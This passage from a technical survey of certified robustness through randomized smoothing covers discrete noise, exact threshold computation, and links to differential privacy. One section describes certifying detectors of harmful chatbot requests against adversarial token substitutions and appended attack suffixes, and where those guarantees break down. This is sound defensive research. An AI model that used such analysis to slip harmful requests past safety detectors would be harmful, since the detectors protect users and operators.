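If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a bit and round the result to 1 when it is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, the bit keeps its value with probability Φ(0.5/σ), which is 0.8 for σ = 0.594. A classifier that receives randomly flipped bits is therefore equivalent to one that receives bits with Gaussian noise and rounds them first, so both certificates apply to it with the same p.

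In 2019, Lee and colleagues computed both bounds for a convolutional network on black-and-white MNIST digits, with α = 0.8 and 100,000 noisy copies per image. The average certified radius was 3.456 pixels with the discrete bound and 1.799 with the Gaussian bound. The thresholds in the table are calculated from the formulas, and the certified accuracies are from Lee and colleagues.

| Changed pixels r | p must exceed, discrete | Certified accuracy | p must exceed, Gaussian | Certified accuracy |
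|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8750 | 92.1% | 0.9538 | 83.0% |
| 2 | 0.9688 | 77.4% | 0.9914 | 55.7% |
| 3 | 0.9922 | 53.9% | 0.9982 | 27.2% |
| 4 | 0.9928 | 52.4% | 0.9996 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 0.9970 | 35.7% | 0.99992 | 2.1% |
| 6 | 0.9990 | 20.2% | 0.99998 | 0% |

The model is the same, so the whole difference comes from the thresholds. The discrete thresholds for three and four changed pixels are nearly equal, so the discrete accuracy falls by only 1.5 points between them. The zero in the last row is due to the sample size. Even when all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower confidence limit is 0.99993, which is too low to certify six pixels under the Gaussian bound. The same sample could certify nine under the discrete bound.

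A second network, trained and tested on inputs with unrounded Gaussian noise, averaged 2.378, which is better than 1.799 but well below 3.456. Lee and colleagues chose α based on its results under the Gaussian certificate, so the choice did not favour their own method.

Rounding can never make the certificate worse. The Gaussian bound is a minimum over all functions of the noisy real numbers with clean probability p. The discrete bound is a minimum over only those functions that depend on the rounded values, and a minimum over fewer candidates cannot be lower. The linear classifier that attains the Gaussian bound adds up how far the noisy values lie to one side, and a model that receives only zeros and ones has no access to those distances. (The discrete bound is itself a worst case, and an exhaustive search by Lee and colleagues found that many more images withstand two changed pixels than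 it certifies.)

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) state the underlying principle more generally in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. The Gaussian guarantee still holds if the Gaussian draw is followed by any fixed operation, such as rounding, projection or a random repair, because the operation treats copies of the clean and the attacked input in the same way. They add that discarding some of the copies, however, can invalidate the guarantee.

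A filter can discard the noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure. *AuditVotes* (2025) adds such a filter to the two-rate noise for networks and to Gaussian noise for images. However, the certificate can be wrong if it uses a label's share of the retained copies as p. Suppose each bit flips with probability 0.2, the base classifier returns A or B according to a single bit, and the filter discards 60% of the copies labelled B. On the clean input, 80% of all copies are labelled A and retained, and 8% are labelled B and retained. A then has 91% of the retained votes, above the 87.5% threshold for one changed bit. After an attacker flips the decisive bit, the retained copies labelled A make up 20% of all copies and those labelled B make up 32%, so B wins.

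Khilji and colleagues also verified label changes in practice, inside the radii that such a substitution gives for the released *AuditVotes* filter. They repair the certificate by counting the discarded copies in the total, without changing the filtered classifier. In the example, the shares are then 0.80 for A and 0.08 for B. The runner-up rule guarantees A only 0.20 of all copies after the attack and allows B up to 0.32, so it correctly does not certify the label.

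## Replacing tokens uniformly at random from the whole alphabet

Uniform substitution keeps each symbol of the input with probability α and otherwise replaces it with one drawn uniformly from the other V − 1 symbols, where V is the size of the alphabet. The alphabet may be the 256 brightness levels of a pixel or the 50,257 tokens of a language model's vocabulary. When V = 2, the noise flips 0s and 1s with the same probability, 1 − α. When V > 2, it can also give a position a symbol that neither the clean nor the attacked input has there.

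As with flipped bits but not masks, the base classifier cannot distinguish the original tokens in the copy from the replacements. Researchers disagree about whether masking or substitution gives better certificates, and the disagreement depends on whether the two are compared at the same clean probability p.

### Three outcomes at each changed position

Let β = (1 − α)/(V − 1) be the probability that the noise replaces a symbol with one particular other symbol. (Masking with the same keep rate has masking probability 1 − α, not β.) Positions where the two inputs agree cancel from the likelihood ratio, as with flipped bits. At a changed position, the noisy copy has the clean symbol, the attacker's symbol or a third symbol.

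| Copy shows | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Factor in the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean symbol | α | β | α/β |
| One of the V − 2 third symbols | (V − 2)β | (V − 2)β | 1 |
| The attacker's symbol | β | α | β/α |

Suppose that a of the r changed positions show the clean symbol, b show the attacker's symbol and the remaining c = r − a − b show third symbols. The probability of this outcome comes from the multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes per trial:

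- clean probability: r!/(a!·b!·c!) · α^a · β^b · ((V − 2)β)^c,
- attacked probability: r!/(a!·b!·c!) · β^a · α^b · ((V − 2)β)^c.

Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio (α/β)^(a − b). The ratio depends only on a − b, which runs from −r to r, so there are 2r + 1 regions. If α is larger than β, the greedy rule starts with the copies that show the clean symbol at every changed position, then takes the rest in decreasing order of the ratio. If α equals β, which happens at α = 1/V, the copy contains no information about the input.

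### One and two changed positions

For a grey image with V = 256 levels and noise that keeps a tenth of the pixels, α = 0.1 and β = 0.9/255 ≈ 0.0035. The regions for one changed pixel are as follows.

| Copy shows | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean level | 0.1000 | 0.0035 | 28.3 |
| A third level | 0.8965 | 0.8965 | 1 |
| The attacker's level | 0.0035 | 0.1000 | 1/28.3 |

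The greedy rule takes the whole first region, which adds α to the clean probability and β to the attacked one. It needs another 0.5 − β of attacked probability to reach one half, and the middle region supplies it at a cost of one to one. The majority rule therefore certifies one changed pixel if p exceeds

α + 0.5 − β = 0.596.

Masking at the same keep rate has an overlap of 0.9 and needs p above 0.6. The thresholds differ by β because substitution turns the attacker's level back into the clean one with probability β, which masking can never do. Under the runner-up rule, substitution requires a lead above 2(α − β) = 0.193, slightly less than the 0.2 required for masking.

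For two changed pixels there are six outcomes, two of which have a ratio of 1, so the number of regions is five.

| Clean levels shown | Attacker's levels shown | Third levels shown | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.00001 | 803 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1793 | 0.0063 | 28.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.8037 | 0.8037 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 1 |
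| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0063 | 0.1793 | 1/28.3 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 | 1/803 |

The first two rows together have a clean probability of 0.1893 and an attacked probability of 0.0063. The remaining 0.4937 needed to reach an attacked probability of 0.5 comes from the copies with ratio 1, so p must exceed 0.683, compared with 0.69 for masking.

Chen and colleagues prove a symmetry that gives the same thresholds more quickly. Swapping the clean symbol and the attacker's symbol at every changed position also swaps the two distributions. So if the bound is ρ at clean probability p, it is 1 − p at clean probability 1 − ρ. Setting ρ to one half shows that the majority threshold equals 1 − ρ(0.5). For one changed pixel, ρ(0.5) = 0.0035 + 0.4 = 0.4035, and the threshold is again 0.596.

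The advantage over masking depends on the size of the alphabet. The table keeps α at 0.1.

| Alphabet size V | One change: p must exceed | Two changes: p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5526 | 0.5975 |
| 256 | 0.5965 | 0.6830 |
| 50,257 | 0.59998 | 0.68996 |
| Masking | 0.6000 | 0.6900 |

Substitution has clearly lower thresholds when the alphabet has 20 symbols, as in a protein written as a string of amino acids, but the difference almost disappears with a vocabulary as large as a language model's.

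At keep rates above one half, uniform substitution can certify one change by the majority rule, but only if the vote is almost unanimous. Masking cannot certify any changes at these rates. Under uniform substitution, the greedy rule has to enter the region that shows the attacker's symbol, so the threshold for certifying one change becomes 1 − β/(2α). With V = 256 and α = 0.6, the threshold is 0.9987, and establishing it at 99.9% confidence takes about 5,300 unanimous copies. With V = 50,257 and α = 0.9, it takes more than six million.

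### Counting over all positions or only the changed ones

Lee and colleagues certified this noise in 2019. They group the copies by two counts taken over the entire input, including the unchanged positions. The first, u, is the number of positions where a copy differs from the clean input, and the second, v, is the number where it differs from the attacked input. Every copy in a group has clean probability α^(n − u)·β^u and attacked probability α^(n − v)·β^v, so the ratio of clean to attacked probability is (α/β)^(v − u).

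The size of a group is a sum over i, the number of unchanged positions that the noise has altered. Each of these i positions can show any of V − 1 symbols. For given u, v and i, u + v − 2i − r of the changed positions must show third symbols, with V − 2 choices for each. The remaining factors count the ways to arrange the outcomes among the positions.

Both u and v run from 0 to n, so there are up to (n + 1)² groups, and finding all their sizes takes on the order of n³ steps. An ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 150,528 and there are up to 22.7 billion groups. Most are empty, because u and v can't differ by more than r. With one changed value (r = 1), 3n = 451,584 groups remain, but they have only three different ratios.

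The probabilities are also too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. At α = 0.2, a typical noisy copy of an ImageNet picture has a probability with more than 322,000 zeros after the decimal point, while double-precision numbers can have only about 324. Taking logarithms would avoid this, but Lee and colleagues point out that the rounding errors would then be uncontrolled.

A rounding error can make a certificate false. The algorithm adds up attacked probability region by region until the sum reaches one half, then returns the clean probability collected so far as the threshold. If errors inflate the attacked probabilities, the sum reaches one half too early and the threshold is too low. A prediction whose p lies between the computed threshold and the true one then gets a certificate, even though some base classifier with that p loses its majority under attack. If errors instead make the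 threshold too high, the only harm is that some predictions that could be certified are not.

Lee and colleagues therefore compute with exact integers of any length. They choose α as a whole percentage, so multiplying every probability by (100·(V − 1))^n turns it into an integer. They replace the one division, in the last region, with a search that always rounds the threshold up. The result exceeds the true threshold by at most 10⁻²⁰ + α^n. For ImageNet, the computation took about four days for each pair of keep probability α and budget r. Running every combination of five keep probabilities and seven budgets would take 140 days in sequence, but the computations can run in parallel. The thresholds do not depend on the model or the image, so each computation is needed only once.

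Counting only over the changed positions, as Bojchevski and colleagues do, avoids nearly all of this work. It gives the multinomial formula above, and the amount of computation doesn't depend on input length or alphabet size. For seven changed colour values there are 36 outcomes and 15 ratios. The thresholds are the same as before, and for small r one can write them as fractions. For example, the threshold for one change at α = 0.1 and V = 256 is exactly 507/850.

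Rounding still needs care when the keep rate is high. For three changed tokens with V = 50,257 and α = 0.9, the threshold is about 5·10⁻¹⁸ below 1, so it rounds to 1 in double precision. By symmetry, the gap equals ρ(0.5), which a program can compute directly. No realistic sample could establish a p this close to 1 anyway.

### ImageNet accuracy in 2019

Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures with some colour values replaced at random, and certified it on 500 test pictures using 100,000 noisy copies of each. They counted each altered colour value of a pixel as one change. The classifier was correct and certified against one change on 53.8% of the pictures, compared with 37.2% for Gaussian noise. For seven changes, the figures were 17.6% and 13.8%. Each figure is the best result over several noise levels.

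Gaussian noise is at a disadvantage because its certificate measures distance. One value can change from 0 to 1, so certifying against a single change requires a Euclidean radius of 1, even though most changes would be smaller.

The accuracies in the next table are from Lee and colleagues, and the thresholds follow from the multinomial formula.

| Keep probability α | Accuracy without attack | r = 1: p must exceed | r = 1: certified | r = 2: p must exceed | r = 2: certified | r = 3: p must exceed | r = 3: certified |
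|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.6% | 0.9980 | 41.2% | 0.9990 | 38.8% | 0.99999 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 65.0% | 0.8976 | 53.8% | 0.9980 | 35.6% | 0.9991 | 33.8% |
| 0.3 | 59.2% | 0.7973 | 51.6% | 0.9962 | 31.4% | 0.9974 | 30.0% |
| 0.2 | 52.4% | 0.6969 | 44.8% | 0.8537 | 39.4% | 0.9790 | 27.0% |
| 0.1 | 35.0% | 0.5965 | 31.4% | 0.6830 | 28.2% | 0.7606 | 24.8% |

Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces accuracy by 1.6 points but raises certified accuracy at r = 1 by 12.6 points, because the threshold drops from 0.998 to 0.898. For two changes, α = 0.2 is best, since its threshold is moderate while the thresholds for α = 0.3 and above are close to 1. For three changes, the order reverses again. At α = 0.4, the third change hardly raises the threshold, so a picture that meets the threshold at r = 2 usually meets it at r = 3 too.

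The first row contains a zero because the sample is too small. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit on p is only 0.99993, and certifying three changes requires 0.99999. About 600,000 unanimous copies would be enough.

### Masking followed by random filling

For the same p and keep rate α, uniform substitution certifies at least as many changes as masking if α is at least 1/V. Chen and colleagues prove this by turning masked copies into substituted ones. They fill each masked position with a symbol drawn uniformly from the whole alphabet. The draw sometimes restores the original symbol, so they also replace a fraction β/α of the visible symbols in the same way, which brings the keep rate back to α. At α = 0.1 and V = 256, that fraction is 3.5%.

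The filling does not depend on the input, only on the masked copy. Any base classifier for substituted copies therefore becomes a randomized base classifier for masked copies if one puts the filling step in front of it, and its votes on the clean and the attacked input stay the same. So every pair of votes that is possible under substitution is also possible under masking. The masking bound is a minimum over a larger set of classifiers and cannot be higher. (The same reasoning showed that rounding Gaussian noise to bits never weakens a certificate.)

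They also show that when α is at least 1/V, a larger alphabet can only lower the bound, and that for any fixed p below 1 the bound converges to the masking bound as V grows. It converges because the chance that noise produces the attacker's symbol or the clean one goes to zero. A worst-case classifier can then treat a copy that shows the clean symbol as proof that the input was clean, as it can under masking. When α is below 1/V, a larger alphabet can raise the bound, because the clean symbol is then rarer in the copies than any other. For example, with α = 0.1, r = 1 and p = 0.5, the bound rises from 0.15 to 0.30 when V goes from 3 to 4.

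For language models, the theorem makes almost no numerical difference. Chen and colleagues computed both radii for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens at two noise levels and six values of p. The two radii were equal in eleven of the twelve cases. In the twelfth, with a quarter of the tokens replaced and p = 0.93754, substitution certified two changes and masking one, because this p is 0.000006 below the threshold at which masking certifies two.

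Levine and Feizi had already given the main objection in 2019, when they compared masking with the noise of Lee and colleagues. The two kinds of noise lead to different values of p because masking shows the base classifier which positions are genuine, while substitution does not. By Levine and Feizi's figures, a noisy copy carries 116,168 bits of information about the image with masking and 50,590 bits with substitution.

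These figures correspond to a colour picture of 150,528 values, each with 256 equally likely levels. A visible value carries 8 bits, so 14,521 visible values carry 116,168 bits. Under substitution with α = 0.1, each value in the copy carries 0.336 bits, because nine out of ten are wrong and nothing shows which ones are correct. Comparing substitution with masking that keeps 14,521 values, a fraction α − β = 0.0965 of the total, is fair because both have a threshold of 0.5965 for one change.

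The match arises because masking with keep rate α − β, then filling only the masks at random, gives exactly uniform substitution with keep rate α. A base classifier that receives the masked copies could do this filling itself, so the best achievable p is at least as high under masking as under substitution. For one change and α up to one half, the thresholds are equal, so an ideal base classifier loses nothing by using masks. For two or more changes, substitution has the lower threshold, but the difference is negligible at V = 256 (0.6830 compared with 0.6836 at r = 2).

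The difference is large for bits. Flipping with α = 0.8 corresponds to masking that keeps 60% of the positions. That masking can't certify any change by majority, whereas flipping certifies one change if p exceeds 0.875. But a defender can choose a lower keep rate for masking, so only an experiment can show which works better. Bojchevski and colleagues found that the two performed almost equally well on the word lists of the citation network, where V = 2.

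On the MNIST digits, masking certified a median of 8 changed pixels, and substitution certified 4. Lee and colleagues had reduced the digits to black and white, but changing one original pixel still changes at most one pixel in the reduced image, so both radii apply to the same attack. The gap may not be due to masking alone, because the networks and sample sizes differed and the choice of α had not favoured substitution.

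The ImageNet results support Levine and Feizi more strongly. Lee and colleagues' network classified 35.0% of the pictures correctly when 10% of the colour values were intact but not marked as such. Levine and Feizi's network classified 61% correctly with 2% of the pixels visible and the rest masked, and its median certified radius was 16 pixels. Substitution certified fewer than 40% of the pictures against even two changed colour values.

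The greedy rule applied to masking gives exactly p − Δ, so the simple formula is tight for majority votes. This is contrary to a separate criticism by Bojchevski and colleagues, who list the masking certificate among those that give up tightness to save computing time.

### Detectors of harmful requests

Chen and colleagues use both kinds of noise to certify detectors that flag harmful requests to a chatbot. In the detector with substitution, the noise replaces each token with probability 0.1, so α = 0.9. A diffusion language model, trained to turn noisy text into clean text, then tries to restore the request. A chat model labels the restored text safe or unsafe. It is instructed not to answer the request and to choose "safe" if the text is unclear. The two models together form the base classifier, and the certificate applies to any such combination.

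Chen and colleagues set the detection threshold at a share of 0.000046 of the noisy copies labelled unsafe. They derived it from harmless prompts in MT-Bench, a collection of test questions for chatbots, drawing 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt. If the detector labels none of the copies unsafe, the true share is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence. They used the same prompts to choose and check the threshold, so they do not claim a false-alarm rate for other harmless requests.

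To certify one changed token at this threshold, the detector must label about 90.00% of the copies of a harmful request as unsafe. The required share rises to about 99.00% for two tokens, 99.90% for three and 99.99% for four. The table gives average certified radii over 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test collection, with chat models from 2023 and 2024. In the last row, the noise replaces single characters, as in the SmoothLLM defence, and the radius is measured in characters.

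| Noise | GPT-4o | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, tokens | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| Substitution, tokens | 2.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 1.02 |
| Substitution, characters | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 2.25 |

The GPT-4o detector with substitution therefore withstands two changed tokens on average. After the attack, however, the certificate guarantees only that about 5 in 100,000 noisy copies still get the label "unsafe". To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one such copy, the defender has to run the detector about 100,000 times on a single request. Computing the full set of certificates, with a million copies per request, took about two weeks on eight H800 graphics processors.

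A stricter threshold quickly removes the guarantee. Averaged over Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-4o, the radius for substitution falls from 1.63 to 1.11 at a threshold of 0.001 and to 0.79 at 0.01. At 0.1 it is zero, as it is for masking. A p of 0.999998 would be enough for substitution to give a guarantee at this threshold, but establishing that at 99% confidence takes about 2.3 million unanimous copies, more than twice as many as Chen and colleagues drew.

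Masking and substitution give similar results in the table, but the difference grows with the noise. When the noise alters three quarters of the tokens, the average radius for Llama-3-8B is 0.86 with masking and 0.08 with substitution. The thresholds are nearly the same for a vocabulary of this size, so the difference must come from the lower p under substitution, as Levine and Feizi argued for images.

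Replacing the diffusion model with GPT-4o has a similar effect. With GPT-4o restoring the text for the Llama-3-8B detector, the average radius is 2.76 for masking and 1.42 for substitution. A masked request shows where words are missing, but in a substituted one GPT-4o has to identify which words are wrong. Chen and colleagues report that it changes too many words and often turns harmful ones into harmless ones. They suggest that a model would need special training for this task. Smaller chat models failed to restore text under either kind of noise, which gave radii of zero.

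The 2.76 also exceeds 2.12, the average limit set by the meaning of the requests, according to the researchers' own annotation. GPT-4o can infer a harmful request from its context even after the decisive words are gone. The detector may then keep flagging a request that has become harmless, and the certificate counts this as robustness.

With Llama-3-8B, repeating each request five times within the prompt raised the average for substitution from 1.54 to 3.94 when a tenth of the tokens were replaced, and from 1.06 to 6.62 when a quarter were replaced. In practice the limits are four and seven tokens, the same as for masking, because the p needed to certify one more could not be established with any feasible sample.

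The largest radii are for attacks on the end of a prompt. Many automated attacks append a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request, so Chen and colleagues also test a setting where the attacker cannot change the beginning. They append 20 repetitions of a padding string to the request and apply noise only to the tokens after the tenth, replacing or masking a quarter of them. For the Llama-3-8B detector, the average certified radius is 6.41 tokens with substitution and 6.57 with masking. Character substitution gives a radius of 5.26 characters.

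The 6.41 is the number of tokens that an attacker may replace in the part exposed to noise, including the padding. It does not cover inserting a suffix of arbitrary length. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the first ten tokens are protected. AdvBench requests are mostly short, so the protected part probably contains most of the harmful content, and the detector can read it in every copy.

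More noise increases the radius in this setting, whereas it reduced the radius when the attacker could change any token. With substitution, the average radius rises from 3.72 at a replacement rate of 0.1 to 11.47 at 0.5. At a rate of 1, it is infinite because the detector uses only the first ten tokens. Chen and colleagues warn against such radii. If a user adds "Do not answer this" to a request for bomb-making instructions, the whole prompt may reasonably count as harmless, but a detector that ignores everything after the tenth token would still flag it.

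## Reaching the same bounds through differential privacy

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one of them. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) gives the example of a study that publishes its participants' average cholesterol level plus random noise. With enough noise, changing one participant's level barely changes the probability of publishing any given number. A robustness certificate similarly requires that changing one word or pixel hardly affect the distribution of altered copies.

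*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) used this connection to build PixelDP, the defence from which randomized smoothing developed. PixelDP's certificate is often weaker than the Neyman–Pearson bound because it summarises the noise in two numbers. A certificate that uses a full privacy description of the noise equals the Neyman–Pearson bound.

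### Positions as database records

Let P and Q be the output distributions of a randomized algorithm on two databases that differ in one record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of outputs,

P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ.

The number ε ≥ 0 limits the ratio of the two probabilities, and δ, between 0 and 1, is an additive allowance. The inequality must also hold with the databases swapped.

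PixelDP treats the input as the database and each pixel as a record. Further computation on a differentially private output cannot weaken the guarantee, so the rest of the classifier can be any function of the noisy values. Lecuyer and colleagues could therefore add Laplace or Gaussian noise after the first layer of a network, or in a small separate network in front of it. They applied the method to Google's Inception network on ImageNet, which was too large for earlier certified defences.

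The step from privacy to votes is short and works for any noise, including finite discrete noise. Let p be a label's average score on the clean input and p′ its average on the attacked one, with scores between 0 and 1. An average of such scores equals the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds t. Applying the privacy inequality at every t gives

p ≤ e^ε · p′ + δ, and so p′ ≥ e^(−ε)·(p − δ).

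With the inputs swapped, the same inequality limits a rival label with clean share p₂ to at most e^ε·p₂ + δ after the attack. By the runner-up rule, the top label is therefore certified if

p > e^(2ε)·p₂ + (1 + e^ε)·δ.

This is the certification condition of Lecuyer and colleagues. It is exact for any δ, even though privacy researchers sometimes describe δ as the chance that a guarantee fails. The only chance of error comes from estimating p and p₂.

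### One change at a time

Under masking, the two inputs give identical copies unless a changed position stays unmasked, which happens with probability Δ. The noise therefore satisfies the privacy inequality with ε = 0 and δ = Δ. The condition becomes p > p₂ + 2Δ, which is the same gap that the Neyman–Pearson bound requires.

The match depends on computing Δ for all r changes together. Privacy guarantees usually cover one changed record, and a rule called group privacy extends them to several. It imagines the attack as a chain of r inputs, each differing from the one before in a single position, and applies the inequality at every link. The result is a guarantee with rε in place of ε and

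δ·(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((r−1)ε))

in place of δ. When ε = 0 this is simply rδ.

For a 100-word text with ten words kept, one changed word gives δ = 0.1, so group privacy gives 0.6 for six changed words. The true Δ is 0.478. Group privacy gives a larger value because it counts a copy once for each changed word it contains, so 0.6 is the expected number of changed words in a copy. The certificate needs only the probability that a copy contains at least one. With the group privacy bound, even a unanimous vote certifies at most four changed words, compared with six using the true Δ.

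### Why the bound for flipped bits is sometimes exact

Suppose each bit flips with probability 0.2. Changing one bit of the input makes any given noisy copy at most four times as likely, so the noise satisfies differential privacy for one change with ε = ln 4 and δ = 0. For r changes, the largest ratio is 4^r and ε = r ln 4.

With two labels, the condition of Lecuyer and colleagues then requires p > 16^r·(1 − p). For one changed bit, p must exceed 0.941, compared with the Neyman–Pearson threshold of 0.875. At p = 0.941, the condition guards against the top label's share falling to 0.235 while the other label's share rises to 0.235. This cannot happen, because the two shares must add up to 1.

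A defender can avoid this loss by applying the privacy inequality to the event "any label but the top one". That event has clean probability 1 − p, so it has probability at most 4^r·(1 − p) after the attack, and

p′ ≥ 1 − 4^r·(1 − p).

The majority rule then certifies the label if p > 1 − 0.5/4^r.

| Changed bits r | Lecuyer condition, two labels | Same ε, applied to the other labels | Neyman–Pearson |
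|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9412 | 0.8750 | 0.8750 |
| 2 | 0.9961 | 0.96875 | 0.96875 |
| 3 | 0.99976 | 0.9922 | 0.9922 |
| 4 | 0.99998 | 0.9980 | 0.9928 |

The last two columns agree up to r = 3 because the Neyman–Pearson bound ρ(p) is piecewise linear, with one piece per region. The steepest piece, at the right-hand end, corresponds to the copies that show the attacker's bit at every changed position. It has slope 4^r and ends at ρ(1) = 1, so the privacy bound is the same line extended to smaller p.

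Those copies have attacked probability 0.8^r, so the last piece starts at a height of 1 − 0.8^r. For three changed bits, this height is 0.488, just below one half, so the privacy line gives the exact threshold. For four, it is 0.590, so the bound crosses one half on the previous piece, which has slope 16. At that crossing, the privacy line, with slope 256, is far below the bound.

Choosing ε = ln 16 instead corrects the fourth row. Only the copies that show all four clean bits are more than 16 times as likely under the clean input as under the perturbed one, so the smallest valid δ is 0.4096 − 16·0.0016 = 0.384. The bound 1 − 16·(1 − p) − 0.384 reaches one half at p = 0.9928, which is the exact threshold.

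### The full privacy profile gives the Neyman–Pearson bound

Any noise distribution satisfies the privacy inequality for many pairs of ε and δ. The privacy profile is the function that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. For one clean and one attacked input it is

δ(ε) = Σ max(0, P(z) − e^ε·Q(z)),

because the event that violates the inequality most consists of exactly the copies with a likelihood ratio above e^ε. The formula also makes sense for negative ε. The claim is that

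ρ(p) = sup over all real ε of e^(−ε)·(p − δ(ε)),

where sup denotes the least upper bound.

To see that the right-hand side is a valid bound, take any base classifier h with clean probability p and attacked vote p′. For every ε,

p − e^ε·p′ = Σ h(z)·(P(z) − e^ε·Q(z)) ≤ δ(ε),

since a weight h(z) between 0 and 1 cannot make the sum larger than the sum of its positive terms. Rearranging gives p′ ≥ e^(−ε)·(p − δ(ε)).

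To show equality, let h* be the greedy solution and t the likelihood ratio of the region where the filling stops. If t is finite, set ε = ln t. Then h* is 1 on every copy where P(z) − t·Q(z) is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. Copies where it is zero add nothing to the sum, so the sum equals δ(ε), the inequality becomes an equality, and the attacked vote is exactly e^(−ε)·(p − δ(ε)). If t is infinite, ρ(p) = 0 and p is at most δ(ε) for every ε. No term of the supremum is then positive, but the terms approach zero as ε grows, so the supremum is also 0.

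Each ε gives a straight line with slope e^(−ε), and ρ is the highest of these lines at each p. On a finite set, ρ depends only on the few lines for which e^ε equals the likelihood ratio of some region. Four flipped bits require five values of ε. Masking requires only ε = 0, apart from the trivial bound of zero, so a single pair of numbers was enough there.

Flipped bits require negative values of ε. With ε ≥ 0 alone, the best bound for a unanimous vote only subtracts the total variation distance, and that bound certifies nothing. The lines with negative ε correspond to applying the ordinary inequality to the other labels with the two inputs swapped, as in the table above.

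### Trade-off functions

Dong and colleagues describe the same curve through the Neyman–Pearson test, used here to decide which of two databases produced an output. The trade-off function for a pair of databases gives, for each a, the lowest possible rate of missed changes among tests with a false-alarm rate of at most a. An algorithm is f-differentially private if no pair of neighbouring databases has a trade-off function that falls below a given function f.

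A base classifier becomes such a test if every label other than the predicted one counts as the decision "attacked". The false-alarm rate is then 1 − p, and the miss rate is the label's share of the vote on the attacked input. For one pair of inputs, therefore,

ρ(p) = f(1 − p).

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues used this link for smoothed classifiers in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024).

Dong and colleagues also prove that a function f from [0, 1] to itself is the trade-off function of some pair of distributions if and only if it is convex, continuous and non-increasing, with f(a) ≤ 1 − a. In terms of votes, ρ can be any convex, continuous, non-decreasing curve that stays between 0 and p.

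One can also convert a trade-off function back into a profile. If f is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two kinds of error leaves it unchanged, then *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) gives the formula as

δ(ε) = 1 + sup over a of (−e^ε·a − f(a)).

For one flipped bit and ε = 0, the best choice is a = 0.2, where f(a) is also 0.2. This gives δ(0) = 0.6, the total variation distance between the two distributions.

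For Gaussian noise, the two fields reached the same bound three months apart. In February 2019, Cohen and colleagues stopped using the name PixelDP because their improved analysis did not involve differential privacy. Three months later, Dong and colleagues introduced Gaussian differential privacy, which compares any privacy problem with the task of telling apart two normal distributions whose means differ by μ standard deviations. Setting μ = d/σ in its trade-off function gives the bound of Cohen and colleagues.

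Dong and colleagues wanted a whole function because a single pair (ε, δ) cannot describe what happens when an algorithm uses the same data repeatedly. In the example of the four flipped bits, ε = ln 4 and δ = 0 fully describe each change on its own. The four changes together satisfy ε = 4 ln 4 and δ = 0, but that pair does not fully describe how hard the two inputs are to distinguish.

### Rényi and other divergences

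The number of regions can become unmanageable. If every position has its own flip rate, it may double with each changed position. Many certificates therefore replace the profile with a divergence, a single number that measures how different two distributions are. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, extend smoothing in this way to arbitrary noise distributions. An f-divergence has the form Σ Q(z)·g(P(z)/Q(z)), where g is a convex function with g(1) = 0. (The letter f in the name has nothing to do with trade-off functions.)

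No classifier can increase such a divergence, so if the base classifier reduces every copy to "label" or "not the label", the divergence between the resulting two-outcome distributions is at most the divergence between P and Q. A defender who knows p can then calculate which values of p′ are possible.

The Rényi divergence of order τ, which is a function of an f-divergence, is

ln(Σ P(z)^τ · Q(z)^(1−τ)) / (τ − 1).

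When the noise acts independently on each position, the sum inside the logarithm is a product of one factor per changed position, so the divergences simply add. For a flip probability of 0.2 and order 2, one changed bit contributes a factor of 0.8²/0.2 + 0.2²/0.8 = 3.25, and four changed bits give 3.25⁴ = 111.6. The possible votes must then satisfy

p′²/p + (1 − p′)²/(1 − p) ≤ 111.6.

Setting p′ to one half shows that the label keeps its majority if p exceeds 0.9978. This calculation doesn't require a list of regions, but the threshold is hardly better than the 0.9980 from pure differential privacy and much stricter than the exact 0.9928.

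Trying more Rényi orders helps to a limited extent. *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (Zhu, Dong and Wang, 2021) derives a trade-off function from each order, takes their maximum at every point, and finds that orders between 0 and 1 noticeably improve the result. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (Riess, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proves that no better rule exists if only the Rényi divergences of the noise are known. The worst cases in the proof are mechanisms with two possible outputs.

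For four flipped bits, even this optimal rule leaves the threshold at 0.9978 to four decimal places. The loss is far greater for masking. At orders of 1 and above, the divergence is infinite because some clean copies are impossible under attack. At every order between 0 and 1, the sum inside the logarithm equals the overlap, which is 0.7265 for three changed words in the 100-word text. A two-outcome mechanism can satisfy all these constraints while giving a label 99.6% of the vote before the attack and 50% after, so Rényi divergences cannot certify three changed words unless p exceeds about 0.996. The exact threshold, which depends only on Δ, is 0.7735.

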